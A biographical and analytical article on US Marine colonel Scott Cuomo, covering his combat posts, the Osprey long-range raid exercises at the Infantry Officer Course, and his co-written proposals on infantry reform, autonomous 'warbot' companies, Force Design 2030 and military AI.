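# Scott Cuomo: Marine Corps officer and writer on military innovation

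## Early career: Helmand and the long-range Osprey exercises

Scott Cuomo is a US Marine Corps colonel and infantry officer who writes about how armed forces adopt new technology. After the US Naval Academy he led platoons, including one in the 2004 battle for Najaf in Iraq, and taught new officers at Quantico, Virginia. He then commanded an infantry company in Afghanistan and ran operations for a battalion aboard Navy ships. He next became director of the Infantry Officer Course, the 13-week school at Quantico that prepares Marine lieutenants to lead infantry platoons, and after that a planner at Marine Corps aviation headquarters. He later pursued doctoral study at Georgetown University, commanded a light armoured reconnaissance battalion and held an advisory post at the Pentagon. By April 2026 he was commanding the Weapons Training Battalion at Quantico. His author page at the online defence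 magazine *War on the Rocks* lists articles up to 2026, several of them on artificial intelligence and written with Benjamin Jensen and Christopher Whyte.

Marine officers begin as second lieutenants and rise through first lieutenant, captain, major and lieutenant colonel to colonel. A lieutenant usually leads a platoon of about forty Marines, divided into squads under sergeants or corporals. A captain commands a company of several platoons, and a lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of several companies. A Marine Expeditionary Unit puts an infantry battalion aboard Navy ships with the unit's own aircraft and supplies. *BLT 2/2 Warlord Earns Silver Star Medal* (Cox, 2011) gives the unit's strength as about 2,200 people under a colonel. The infantry battalion and the units attached to it are called a battalion landing team.

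### From Annapolis to company command

Two short biographies list Cuomo's posts without dates. They are the U.S. Marine Corps' *Colonel Scott Cuomo* and Marine Military Expos' fuller *Col Scott Cuomo*, which accompanied a talk at a trade show in April 2026. The second lists more than 24 years of service, which suggests he was commissioned in about 2001. Cuomo started as a rifle platoon commander in Bravo Company, 1st Battalion, 4th Marines, became the company's second in command, and then took over the battalion's Combined Anti-Armor Team B.

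The first firm date in Cuomo's career is 5 August 2004. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Battle*, a study of the Najaf fighting, Francis Kozlowski names First Lieutenant Scott A. Cuomo as leader of Team B, a unit of Humvees with guided missiles, machine guns and automatic grenade launchers. Militia loyal to the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had opened heavy fire on Marines going to the aid of a police station, and the battalion commander called Team B forward from a base about 50 kilometres away. At 14:30 militiamen ambushed the convoy about 1,500 metres short of the battle. The two leading Humvees turned towards the fire, and the convoy got through. By mid-afternoon four of Cuomo's vehicles had relieved other units at the traffic circle at the centre of the fighting.

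The militia were firing that day from a cemetery inside a zone that Coalition forces could not enter or shell at will. The Marines needed permission for supporting fire on each target there, and sometimes waited 20 to 30 minutes for an answer. These constraints are relevant to the exercises a decade later.

Cuomo next taught at the Infantry Officer Course and at the basic course that all new Marine officers attend. The dates are less certain for these years, but he was a captain and writing about the school by January 2008, when the website Small Wars Journal reprinted an article from the *Marine Corps Gazette*, the Corps' professional magazine. In that article, *Training a “Hybrid” Warrior at the Infantry Officer Course*, Cuomo and Donlon (2008) discussed whether a proof-of-concept exercise at the school would become permanent. Five years later, the Corps also called the Osprey flights a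 proof of concept.

His schooling, also undated, covered infantry, staff and aviation work. He completed the two entry courses at Quantico, Expeditionary Warfare School, the School of Advanced Warfighting (which trains planners) and the Weapons and Tactics Instructor Course (which Marine aviation runs). He also completed Command and Staff College by correspondence.

### The company in Helmand

Cuomo's company, Fox Company of the 2nd Battalion, 2nd Marines, was in Helmand province, in southern Afghanistan, by 27 December 2009. Cox reports that Taliban machine-gunners surrounded one of its squads that day in a part of the province where Marines had not worked before. Henderson (2010) reports in *Marines eliminate nearly a dozen Taliban, save two in Garmsir firefight* that other parts of the battalion were patrolling Garmsir district in February 2010.

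The account of what Cuomo did there comes mainly from an interview he gave at Quantico in 2014 to two defence writers. In *The GCE Drives USMC Aviation Innovation* (GCE stands for ground combat element, the infantry side of a Marine force), Laird and Timperlake (2014) write as open admirers of the Corps and rely on Cuomo's own recollection. He had 388 personnel to cover an area of 25 by 15 kilometres, roughly one person per square kilometre. After several clearing operations, he divided the company into 12 operating areas, each under a young officer or a non-commissioned officer. For the last three months, the senior Marine at one position was a lance corporal, a rank most Marines reach within their first few years.

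A company spread that thinly depends on its outposts sharing information, which at first they did mostly by radio. Voice radio works well enough for a warning or a request for help, but it is poor for building a shared record because someone has to be listening and write the message down. An outpost learns what its neighbour heard last week only if headquarters remembers to pass it on.

The company then received Enhanced Company Operations, a system of tactical radios, ruggedised computers, cameras and data controllers that weighed nearly 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and could be carried on a Marine's back. The squads used it to send daily updates to Cuomo's headquarters, which combined them into a single intelligence picture that it sent back to the squads. A squad leader who heard a claim from one tribal elder could check it against what elders elsewhere had told other squads. The headquarters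 also used the network to distribute news to the Marines and sometimes to villagers. Over time, it built a database that helped the Marines show local elders that they and the Afghan forces could find and kill insurgents while protecting civilians. Laird and Timperlake conclude that the system helped "to shape perceptions as well" as to gather intelligence.

Military writers use the term "battle network" for the sensors, communications, people and weapons that together find a target, decide what to do and act. The company in Helmand had all of these before the new equipment arrived, but the equipment changed its communications and let junior leaders at the edge of the network know more. Cuomo explains persuasively how this worked, but he gives no figures, such as the number of attacks or false reports caught, that would separate the equipment's effect from that of the earlier clearing operations.

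### An aircraft faster than its information

By February 2011 the battalion had joined the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit and was training to deploy, with Cuomo as the landing team's operations officer. During the deployment, in the Middle East, his ship had to stay near one spot offshore for a particular mission. The Marines could still reach training areas on land because they had the MV-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter but flies like an aeroplane, carrying troops farther and faster. With the older CH-46 helicopter, he told Laird and Timperlake, they would have been stuck aboard. The experience led him to think that the Corps had bought a longer-range aircraft without working out how infantry should use that range, and that Marines with Ospreys could take on some missions normally left to special operations forces.

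A photograph in *Infantry Officers Course* (Green, 2013) shows Cuomo, now a major, speaking at the school on 27 March 2013, and by that December official accounts call him its director. The school ran four classes a year and produced around three hundred infantry and ground intelligence officers. His superiors told him to add the Osprey to the curriculum and let him decide how. He and Captain Jason Deane, an instructor, went to the air station at New River, North Carolina, and asked a Colonel Seymour why Marines could not fast-rope from the aircraft (slide down a thick rope while it hovers). "Who told you that!" Seymour replied, and sent them to VMX-22, a nearby squadron that tests new Marine aircraft and tactics.

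Fast-roping mattered because of the Osprey's size. The aircraft needs about half a football field to land, as Deane explained to Ramos in *Marine officers leading the way with fast rope concept training*, and towns seldom have that much open space. Lieutenants waiting to start the course practised on a 50-foot tower and then from the aircraft, with loads of up to 70 pounds. In *Infantry Officers Course Marines fast rope from VMX-22’s Osprey*, Estrada (2013) quotes the squadron's safety director, Major Christopher Meixell, as saying that the best height is about 30 feet, because Marines struggle to control their speed from higher up and the downwash pushes the rope too far back if the aircraft is lower. Meixell also said that many infantrymen were hesitant about roping from the Osprey, and that the course director wanted new officers to arrive in their units keen on it.

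### Quantico to Parris Island, March 2013

The first long flight was a night raid from Quantico to the Marine recruit depot at Parris Island, South Carolina, about 500 miles away. Deane later described it in a *Gazette* article, which Laird and Timperlake quote at length. He asked whether a platoon or more could rope out of Ospreys at night, with each Marine carrying 50 to 60 pounds, at acceptable risk. He also asked whether the unit could keep voice and data links during about two hours in the back of the aircraft, and whether it could reach its headquarters once it was on the ground 500 miles away.

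The plan called for two Ospreys to carry at least a platoon, which had to descend by rope because the scenario put suspected mines in the main landing zones. One aircraft developed a hydraulic leak. The other went on alone, and 22 Marines, about half a platoon, roped into the objective.

The communications links did not work well enough in flight. After take-off, the lieutenants received no news of the enemy at the objective until they were ten minutes away. On a flight of about two hours, they went some 110 minutes without an update, then had ten minutes to absorb the new information, change the plan and tell their Marines, in the dark and over the noise of the engines. Deane called this "an unacceptable information gap." The gap hardly matters on a short helicopter flight, because the report a platoon reads before boarding is still current when it lands, but it became a serious problem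 over the longer distances the Osprey could fly.

A second difficulty was that the Osprey outran every American attack helicopter. Unless commanders had moved those helicopters close to the target beforehand, supporting fire would have to come from ships, jets or armed drones. Deane noted that such aircraft might be overhead for hours before the infantry landed. So useful pictures of the objective might well exist, with no way of getting them to the people flying towards it. It was also unclear who would approve the fire when the commander was hundreds of miles away, and that distance was enough to slow approval, as politics had at Najaf.

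The interview gives the date of Deane's article as both January 2013 and January 2014. Only the second fits, since the raid took place in March 2013. But according to the interview, General Schmidle, the Corps' head of aviation, read the article and offered help before the next exercise, in August 2013. Either Schmidle saw an earlier version or the interview has the order wrong.

### Camp Blanding, August 2013

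Schmidle's help included a Shadow, an unmanned surveillance aircraft. The second exercise lasted 96 hours and sent a company landing team, a company reinforced to fight on its own, about 600 miles from Quantico to Camp Blanding in Florida. The team carried out a raid to destroy a target, then acted as the first wave for a larger force. The planners wanted to know whether separated platoons could work under a company headquarters that reported back to Quantico, which stood in for a ship or a staging base. They also wanted to know what power equipment Marines would need in hot, thickly wooded country.

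The Shadow was the clear failure because it needed too large a support team to accompany a light force arriving by air. Laird and Timperlake judge it "not expeditionary in any sense of the word." After the exercise, the infantry wanted a drone they could throw out of the back of an Osprey. The two writers quote a report by an unnamed author who went further and proposed storing "kamikaze" drones of between 5 and 100 pounds in the cargo space, so that the Marines who direct supporting fire could use them as needed.

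### Twentynine Palms to Fort Hood, December 2013

On 15 December students flew about 1,100 miles from Twentynine Palms, California, to Fort Hood, Texas, and roped down into a mock city to secure an embassy and rescue its staff. Cuomo had chosen the distance based on his own experience of what an evacuation in Africa would require. The flight was also the final test for one class. *USMC Long Range Raid* (2014), published by SLDinfo, the defence website that also carried the interview, describes it as part of a three-week field exercise of live-fire and urban training.

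The main question was whether Marines could complete a crisis mission of more than 1,000 miles within one night. Cuomo told Main (2013), in *Marine infantry officer students conduct 1,100-mile raid*, that the first aircraft used to take off six hours after the force received its mission. He said the force could now leave at the first warning and be two hours closer to the objective while it planned. A tablet in the cabin received images and video from nearby aircraft.

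That is a real gain if the links hold, but it also makes the force more dependent on them. A platoon that takes off before it has a plan and then loses contact is worse off than one that spent the six hours on the ground. Neither Cuomo nor the official account records how often the tablet lost its connection. The recorded shortcoming is that the infantry had too few Marines trained to direct air strikes, and too little of the gear they use, to exploit the aircraft supporting them. There had been a similar finding at Camp Blanding. Main writes that only the Marine Corps had a proven capability for missions of this magnitude, but the report is a Marine public affairs story and doesn't compare the flight with anything in the other services.

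### San Clemente Island, March 2014

The fourth exercise, on 24 March 2014, covered by far the shortest distance by air. Its objective was on San Clemente Island, about 70 miles off the coast of southern California (Kimbrel, Lamberth and Pennington, *Marines Conduct Raid With Assistance of New Technology*, 2014). About 100 students flew there from Twentynine Palms (SLDinfo, *A San Clemente Long Range Raid Exercise*, 2014). In the scenario, the enemy had anti-ship cruise missiles at one end of the island and an airfield 23 kilometres away. The Marines landed at the far end, walked through the night carrying 100 pounds or more, and took the airfield so that F-35B jets could use it. Cuomo said the Navy could then bring its main amphibious ship forward.

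This time the planners targeted the gap Deane had described. One specially fitted Osprey carried a communications gateway and a Wi-Fi network that linked the squads' tablets. A test aircraft with the F-35's sensors flew over the island and sent information about the objective to the Marines on their way in. They received maps and images, and could text one another between aircraft. After landing, they scouted ahead with a small drone, the Wasp. The planners also wanted to test how well the links worked once the force was on the ground, and how supporting fire was approved at every stage.

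Colonel Michael Orr, who commanded VMX-22, told SLDinfo (2014) that the aim was to give platoon and squad leaders an air picture that would normally stay in an operations centre. He wanted to use ordinary tablets and applications instead of costly single-purpose equipment. The approach resembled the one in Helmand, with aircraft now doing much of the reporting that squads had done on foot.

No published account of San Clemente mentions a failure, which is hard to believe of a first attempt this complex. The accounts probably left failures out. None reports how late the images arrived, how much of the flight they covered, or how fire was approved in practice. The arrangement also depended on one gateway aircraft, and Parris Island had already shown how easily a single Osprey can drop out. SLDinfo also credits F-35s with removing the missile threat, but the aircraft it names was a stand-in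 carrying sensors, so any strike was presumably simulated.

Cuomo told his interviewers that he hoped to get a similar system to the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit later in 2014. By that September he had left the school, and Marchetti (2014), in *Infantry Officer Course at MCAS Yuma*, names Major George Flynn as director. The exercises continued that month, with 55 students flying 220 nautical miles in CH-53 helicopters to rescue Americans from a hotel. Kurkimilis (2014), in *Infantry Officers Course*, describes the students using tablets to exchange messages between aircraft and ground units. Cuomo next served at Marine Corps aviation headquarters as operational planner and the officer responsible for integrating the infantry with the aircraft that carry and support it.

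## Writing on infantry, robots and Marine Corps reform

Cuomo went from aviation headquarters to Georgetown University under the Commandant of the Marine Corps Strategist Program, while still a serving officer. In 2018 he published several articles in *War on the Rocks*, all co-written. The first two were about infantry squads and their leaders.

### The close-combat articles

Scales, Cuomo and Cummings reported in *When Dauntless Isn't Enough* (2018) that only 19 per cent of the Marine Corps' 648 active-duty rifle squads were led by a trained sergeant, as the Corps' own rules required. Robert Scales is a retired Army major general, and Jeff Cummings was a Marine infantry officer teaching at Expeditionary Warfare School. They wrote that infantry had suffered more than 80 per cent of American casualties since 1945, although all the country's infantry would fit into one football stadium. The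 Corps was instead spending $130 million to $150 million on each F-35B or F-35C jet, and another $11 million to train a pilot. They added that the jets could do nothing about the small armed drones that infantry would now face when fighting in a city.

They modeled their remedy on Top Gun, the Navy's school for fighter pilots. In 1967 American losses in air combat over Vietnam nearly matched the enemy's, and the services responded with advanced schools and new aircraft. The ratio of Marine infantry deaths to enemy deaths inside the houses of Fallujah in 2004 was similar. The three authors wanted a joint school at Fort Bliss, Texas, running three 14-week courses a year for 450 students each. Students would complete 80 simulated and 80 live-fire exercises for each of three settings (cities, jungle, and mountains or cold), then lead their units for at least two years.

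The casualty share is weak evidence for such a school, because infantry fight at close range and would take most of the losses however well they trained. The comparison with pilots is also loose, because pilots got better aircraft as well as better schools. The figure of 19 per cent is stronger evidence because it compares the Corps with its own standard.

In February 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis set up a Close Combat Lethality Task Force to improve infantry units across the services. The next month, in *Ten Ways to Fix the U.S. Military's Close Combat Lethality* (Cummings, Cummings and colleagues, 2018), Cuomo, Steven Cummings, Jeff Cummings, John Kivelin and John Spencer offered the task force a programme of reforms. They asked for higher aptitude requirements, squads that stay together, and triple the spending on infantry, in a fund that Congress would bar the services from using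 for anything else. They also wanted annual hearings on infantry readiness and $4.6 billion a year for experiments. They calculated that for the price of one F-35B Mattis could buy 1,085 Spike missiles, which an infantryman guides through a fibre-optic cable. Their timetable was careless, because it called for a new school to be built by January 2019 under the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which began nine months later.

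One of the experiments they suggested involved long-range loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle until they or their operators find a target and then dive into it. Infantry might use them to control coastal waters.

### The warbot company

That suggestion became a full proposal in June, when the Marine Corps was under pressure to explain its purpose. The Senate Armed Services Committee had questioned whether marines could still force a landing against an enemy with precision weapons, and had raised the idea of confining one service to minor conflicts. In *Marine Warbot Companies* (2018), Cummings, Cuomo and two Marine drone officers, Olivia Garard and Noah Spataro, responded by arguing that the Corps' existing plans required too much of the Navy. For instance, operating 36 F-35Bs from three forward refuelling sites would take 666 tons of cargo a day.

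Their design started from the ordinary rifle company, which they wanted to work like a miniature Marine Expeditionary Unit. Each company's aircraft would be small surveillance drones, loitering munitions and more than 100 autonomous weapons guided by artificial intelligence. Platoons and squads would spread out, some aboard Navy ships and others under thick vegetation ashore, and Ospreys, helicopters and fast boats would move them. The authors reasoned that China could not watch so many small groups at once. Junior leaders would act on their commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders.

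The new weapons would extend the infantry's reach. A standard rifle is effective to about 800 metres. The Switchblade, a loitering munition that the Corps had just ordered, could fly 6 miles and search for ten minutes, and other autonomous aircraft had flown 500 miles.

Each weapon would have four settings. On "safe" it would not operate. A marine could control it within line of sight, or over a communications link at longer range. If the enemy interfered with those links, it would become fully autonomous.

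People would still decide whether to fight. The government would judge whether an attack on an ally obliged the United States to respond, and commanders would set the rules of engagement in advance. The Corps would select warbot leaders and train them to understand the algorithms. These leaders would mark out sectors in which autonomous weapons could find and attack targets without further approval. Cummings and colleagues describe the human as the one who "starts the loop", a much smaller role than approving each strike.

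The Osprey exercises had shown how easily links fail, so planning for their loss made sense. But under this scheme, the enemy could end human control by jamming the link. The weapon would then have to tell a troopship from a ferry or a fishing boat by itself, in some of the world's busiest waters. The article gives no error rate for that task and doesn't discuss the obvious alternative, a weapon that turns back or shuts down when it loses contact.

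The authors' main aim was to deter China, so they wanted American leaders to explain the weapons to it, much as nuclear powers explain theirs, in enough detail for it to see what it would lose by attacking an ally.

### A war imagined for 2025

After readers asked for more detail, *How the Marines will Help the U.S. Navy and America's Allies Win* (Cuomo, Garard and colleagues, September 2018) described a scenario. Many thousands of enemy troops are 300 miles from allied territory where undersea cables come ashore, and at 16 knots they will arrive in about 20 hours. A warbot company of around 200 marines is already in the country and takes up positions within three hours. Three more companies arrive, one by fast attack craft and two by Osprey, the last after a five-hour flight of 1,200 miles. With ten hours left, the commander has more than 1,000 people and nearly 1,000 loitering munitions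 in place, and marines can 3D-print hundreds more munitions.

Four companies of 200 total 800, and the article doesn't explain the difference. More seriously, the story stops before anyone fires and ends with a question to readers about what the enemy would do next. Up to then, the enemy has not struck the Ospreys' bases, jammed anything or changed course, and the allied governments have agreed to everything at once. So the scenario illustrates the concept but can't show that it would deter anyone.

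The actual Marine Corps of 2025 differed from the one in the scenario. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design Update* (2025), published that October, infantry units would begin receiving loitering munitions only in fiscal year 2026. Each rifle squad was to include a marine to operate small armed drones, which is the closest match to the warbot idea. The job of attacking ships from land went mainly to specialised units with a missile launcher called NMESIS. The Corps fielded the first six launchers in 2023 and expects full batteries of 18 only in fiscal year 2033. According to Smith (2026), in *Statement of General Eric M. Smith Commandant of the Marine Corps*, the launcher's range is more than 100 nautical miles. The scenario's longest-range drones could reach 500 miles. The Corps is also still far from printing hundreds of weapons near the front. It has 37 mobile workshops that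 can make parts in the field, but Smith reports that data rights and cybersecurity rules limit their use.

The four officers were right that armed drones would reach the squad and that marines ashore would threaten ships, but they expected both to happen much sooner and in the same rifle company.

### Pressure short of war

Ewen Levick, an Australian defence editor and former soldier, thought warbot companies addressed the wrong problem. In *Marine Warbot Companies are a Right of Boom Solution*, published by War on the Rocks, he accepted that they could help to deter an invasion, but thought China was unlikely to risk one because it was getting what it wanted without war. He wrote that China had already used fishing boats, coastguards and oil rigs to occupy reefs above at least seven undersea cables. Warbots might stop a landing, but he doubted they would be any use against news stories and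 oil rigs.

The four marines answered in October with *Not Yet Openly at War, but Still Mostly at Peace* (Cuomo, Spataro and colleagues, 2018), which used two terms from that year's National Defense Strategy. Forces in the "contact layer" compete with rivals below the level of armed conflict, while those in the "blunt layer" slow or stop an attack. They argued that warbot teams would do both because they would live and work beside allies all the time. In peacetime, the teams would board suspect ships, watch sea traffic and help after disasters.

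The article applied this to five places: the South China Sea, the Strait of Malacca, the Bab-el-Mandeb between Yemen and Djibouti, the Barents Sea and the Bering Strait. About 82 per cent of China's daily oil imports passed through Malacca. Off Alaska, the teams would help an overstretched Coast Guard. Cuomo and his co-authors again attacked spending on the F-35B, which had just been used in combat for the first time, bombing a fixed Taliban target in Afghanistan. They put the cost in flight hours alone at around $500,000. The *Marine Corps Gazette* published a version in February 2019 as *Not Yet Openly at War, But Still Mostly at Peace* (Cuomo, Garard and colleagues, 2019).

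The marines and Levick disagreed mainly about why American forces had failed to stop China from occupying the reefs. The marines blamed patrols that sailed through and left. Levick had pointed out that China advanced even though American troops were permanently based nearby, in Okinawa and Guam. Constant presence might reassure a nervous ally, but most of the peacetime tasks on the marines' list need boats and patience more than autonomous weapons. The marines also don't say how many teams five regions would require.

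### Force Design 2030

General David Berger became commandant in 2019 and published his reorganisation plan, Force Design 2030, the following spring. The Corps would give up all its tanks, much of its cannon artillery and some aircraft squadrons, and cut its infantry battalions from 24 to 21. In return, it would get more drones and anti-ship missiles, and its rocket batteries would increase from seven to 21. Cuomo and his warbot co-authors, who had until then criticised the Corps' priorities, supported the plan.

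Early critics feared that a force shaped for islands in the Pacific would be less useful elsewhere. In *Getting the Context of Marine Corps Reform Right*, Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues (2020) defended the reform plan by testing this concern against the 2017 battle for Mosul, a long fight in a dense Iraqi city. They found that dispersed infantry, armed drones and precise long-range rockets had all been valuable there. Drones had played a part in about four-fifths of the 61,723 air strikes on Islamic State in the two years before the battle. But the comparison covers only what the plan added, so it leaves open how marines would have managed in Mosul without tanks, which was the critics' worry. Cuomo and his colleagues also urged the Corps to set up a dedicated experimental force, with Navy units in it from the start, instead of borrowing units between deployments.

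The dispute became much more bitter in 2022, when retired generals including Charles Krulak, a former commandant, Anthony Zinni and Paul Van Riper publicly attacked the plan. Owen West, a fellow marine, drew lessons for the plan from the Edsel, Ford's famous failed car. Cuomo (2022) replied alone that July in *On-the-Ground Truth and Force Design 2030 Reconciliation*, sorting the objections into five: too little consultation, a weaker ground force, weaker aviation, doubtful supply, and a lack of support from the Navy and from commanders outside the Pacific.

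He wrote part of the article while commanding the 2nd Light Armored Reconnaissance Battalion, a scouting unit, and Task Unit 61.2.4.2, an experimental formation within Task Force 61/2. The Marine-led task force was under the Navy's 6th Fleet, which covers Europe and Africa. His official U.S. Marine Corps biography describes a reconnaissance and counter-reconnaissance deployment in the Baltic and Black Sea regions. The article concentrates on May and June 2022 in Estonia and the Baltic, where his marines used drones, radar and Estonian patrol boats to tell the fleet what was moving at sea.

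That experience supports his answer on supply. The war in Ukraine took priority for transport aircraft and delayed the unit's flights six times in ten days. The marines packed their equipment into cases and bags, travelled mostly by commercial means, and arrived within 96 hours. They ate in Estonian mess halls, and when a radar cable failed they bought another in a nearby town. Cuomo was judging a unit he had led, and he concedes that this happened in peacetime and that resupply under fire remained an open question.

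Critics claimed that the infantry was being cut by more than 41 per cent. Cuomo put the cut at 10 to 20 per cent, but his own figures give a slightly higher range. Going from 24 battalions of 896 marines to 21 battalions with 60 to 100 fewer marines each is a cut of 18 to 22 per cent. The critics' figure is still about twice that.

Cuomo believed he would probably have died in Iraq without Marine tank crews. Even so, he argued that a modernised tank, at nearly 80 tons, was too heavy for the Navy's landing hovercraft, and that the Army could provide tanks when marines needed them, as it had at Najaf. His examples all come from land wars in which the Army was already present, so they offer little evidence about a landing on an island where it is not.

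Cuomo also rejected the claim that the plan cut aircraft by a third, but gave no figure of his own. Instead, he counted small drones as aircraft, including 3,659 loitering munitions due to reach infantry and reconnaissance units. This is reasonable for scouting and light strikes, since crewed aircraft aren't always available. During one exercise, a company on San Clemente Island had only one of the four F-35Bs scheduled. But a loitering munition flies once and carries no troops, so a total that includes them obscures what the Corps lost.

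On consultation, he pointed to years of open debate in *War on the Rocks* and elsewhere, and quoted senior commanders in support of the plan. He ended by inviting the critics to Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, to watch the new units at work, join wargames and discuss the results.

### The reorganisation in 2026

Berger's successor, General Eric Smith, has continued the reorganisation, with changes, under the shorter name Force Design. The Corps had planned three littoral regiments, built to fight from coasts and islands, with the third possibly on Guam, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Force Design Initiative*. It has since dropped the third, as Defense One reported in *Marine Corps axes plan for third littoral regiment* (2025), and is keeping the 4th Marine Regiment as infantry. Squads grew to 15 marines in experiments and then went back to 13, as South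 (2025) describes in *Back to 13-Marine squads and a new company for infantry battalions*. By October 2025 the Corps had ten batteries of HIMARS, its truck-mounted rocket launcher.

Light armoured reconnaissance battalions like the one Cuomo commanded are becoming mobile reconnaissance battalions. Marine Corps Times (2025) reported that the Corps has approved new companies for them with high-speed boats, which suit the kind of coastal scouting his marines tried in the Baltic.

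Ships are the main weakness. Smith told Congress in May 2026 that he needed three Marine Expeditionary Units at sea at all times, but too few of the Navy's 32 amphibious ships were ready. The smaller landing ship meant to carry marines between islands is also late. In August the Corps released *Ground Combat Element 2040* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), a plan for its ground forces that pursues artificial intelligence and robotics but calls the individual marine "our most critical asset". On 20 October, an artillery battalion at Camp Lejeune became the Corps's first medium missile battalion, which will operate anti-ship missiles alongside its existing artillery (Terrill, 2026).

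## Writing on artificial intelligence with Jensen and Whyte

Cuomo began working on artificial intelligence in 2015, when senior officers asked him to review new military AI programmes and work out how these would change war, according to Heather Venable's review of *Information in War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Two academics, Benjamin Jensen and Christopher Whyte, later joined him. Jensen taught at Marine Corps University and had written a book on how the US Army changes its doctrine. Whyte, of Virginia Commonwealth University, studies cybersecurity and the use of information technology in war. Together the three published a wargame proposal in 2018, a journal article in 2019, a book in 2022 and four essays in 2023.

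### The doctorate, the commission and the Pentagon

The Strategist Program gave Cuomo several years to study. The U.S. Marine Corps announced it in August 2016 as a six-year pilot to produce officers with doctorates for senior strategy posts. The first selection board chose two of 40 applicants, who were to start in autumn 2017, according to the Marine Corps' report on the board's results (2016). Cuomo was in the programme by June 2018, before a second group could have started courses, so he was presumably one of the two.

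Under the plan, each officer would take courses for two years at a civilian university near Washington, then spend two years at Marine Corps University writing a dissertation and helping the faculty. Cuomo would therefore be at the institution where Jensen taught. In return, graduates owed the Corps six years of service. Cuomo earned his doctorate in Georgetown's Government Department, and his author notes included his doctoral title by July 2023.

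Those notes also describe him as the Marine Corps' "representative" on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress set up the commission, which issued its final report in 2021. Cuomo was not a commissioner. The Corps probably sent him to work with the commissioners, so the title alone is no reason to credit him with the commission's recommendations.

When the 2023 essays appeared, Cuomo was in his next Pentagon job, which was closer to decisions about new weapons. The Marine Corps gives his title as Senior U.S. Marine Corps Advisor for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities, in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy.

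### A wargame that collects data

In *Wargaming with Athena*, Jensen, Cuomo and Whyte (2018) proposed using wargames, simulated conflicts in which people make the decisions, to produce data for software that helps commanders decide. Such software has to learn from records of commanders' decisions, and the American armed forces had few in usable form because nobody had organised their exercise databases for machine learning. Marine Corps University was already experimenting with a platform called Athena. Jensen's team had run tournaments to find commercial computer games that were realistic but easy to play, and in one of them players fought a modern Russian force.

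In the proposal, an officer logs on and plans an operation, such as an air assault in support of an amphibious landing. A voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa supplies definitions and historical examples. As the officer plays, the software records each choice, such as the use of cover and overlapping fields of fire. It compares the results with those of the best players and suggests improvements.

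The recordings go into a database, which developers use to build AI tools. They might build one that manages supplies and test whether players do better with it in the game. They could also have the software point out a player's biases and check whether that changes who wins. Every test adds more data. Eventually Athena would run battles by itself and propose new tactics, which thousands of people could try in tournaments.

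The games were also meant to find talented commanders. General Robert Neller, then commandant, had asked for an "Ender's Game battle lab", named after the novel in which a military school uses games to find its best leader.

The weak point is that the recordings show how officers play a commercial game. If its designers have made artillery too strong or supply too easy, the best players will exploit that, and a tool trained on their choices will learn to exploit it too. Testing the tool in the same game wouldn't expose the error. That September, Schuety and Will (2018) extended the idea to drones in *An Air Force ‘Way of Swarm’*. The two Air Force officers wanted software to play millions of rounds of a game, such as the defence of an air base, until it found the best rules for each drone to follow. They also proposed testing the drones in the field and feeding the results back into the game,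 which would partly address the problem.

Jensen and colleagues warned about bias, citing a Google image system that had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They wrote that a similar flaw in a targeting system could direct American forces to attack misidentified civilians in a city. They thought wargames would show how people weigh data against intuition under stress. Such games might reveal whether officers trust a faulty warning too readily, but not the fault in the image system, which depends on real photographs.

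### "Never replace"

Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte end the article by predicting that AI will support operational judgment but "never replace" it, although a few lines earlier they say only that replacement is unlikely. They argue that expert judgment in war combines instinct, long practice and a feel for the situation, and that the human ability to cope with extreme uncertainty is the hardest thing to reproduce in a machine. To illustrate the limits of machines, they cite Alan Turing's expectation that a chess program would play well but occasionally make a catastrophic mistake. Chess is a poor example, because a computer had beaten the world champion in 1997. Three weeks after the article appeared, Cuomo also publicly supported the warbot company, whose weapons could find and attack targets without further approval.

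Wargame staff have since used language models for part of their work. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield described one trial at the US Army War College in War Room, the college's online journal, in September 2025. Students played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days. After each turn, the staff gave both sides' plans to a language model to identify where the plans collided and recommend an outcome. The staff hadn't given the model any criteria for judging, so it generated its own, including the balance between risk and decisive action.

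For major battles, the staff decided who won and the model estimated the losses. In one turn, the model generated a report that a southern landing had failed and two Chinese amphibious brigades had lost about 70 per cent of their strength. Its output sometimes contained made-up facts, which instructors had to correct. Instructors also changed outcomes to suit the lesson. The three organisers judged the results "universally positive".

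The trial shows that a model can do some of an umpire's work, including work that calls for judgment. It is weak evidence on whether models could replace human umpires, because its design left the largest decisions to people and the organisers report no comparison between the model's rulings and those of experts working alone.

Jensen later gave AI a larger role. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where he is a senior fellow, he, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross proposed that language models play some of the people in wargames. A game about China needs someone to play the Chinese leadership, and suitable players are expensive and hard to recruit. A model trained on the right material could take that role, and analysts could then run many short games with different starting conditions for the cost of one. They still put a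 human "always in the loop", designing the game and looking for flaws in its logic. This claim is narrower than the one in 2018, because people stay in charge of the analysis while software replaces some of the players whose decisions they study.

### The danger of speed

A year after Athena, the three wrote for scholars of international relations, who had paid the subject little attention. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2019) argued in *Algorithms at War* that AI could transform how states fight but would also complicate how leaders think and how government agencies deal with one another. Linked AI systems might make war so fast that people lost control of parts of it, which could make crises less stable. They called for educating decision makers, holding people accountable and restraining irresponsible use. Those concerns are in tension with the warbot company, whose weapons would keep operating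 without a human controller once the enemy jammed their links.

### Why some armed forces adopt technology well

*Information in War* (October 2022), by Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, shifted the focus from what AI might do to whether an armed force could use it. They start from the view that a new technology doesn't produce a military advantage by itself. Information helps only when a battle network can combine it and use it to direct scarce forces, as Cuomo's company had done on a small scale in Helmand.

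They borrow two terms from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. "Channel capacity" is the amount of information that can move through an organisation. Officers, scientists and civilian officials can exchange ideas in an open organisation, while old software and structures hinder them in a closed one. "Source coding" refers to the ideas people use to make sense of a new technology. They describe resonance as high when those ideas connect the technology to a way of fighting. A force needs both openness and high resonance, because an attractive idea can still fail in a closed organisation, and an open organisation can experiment for years without changing how it fights.

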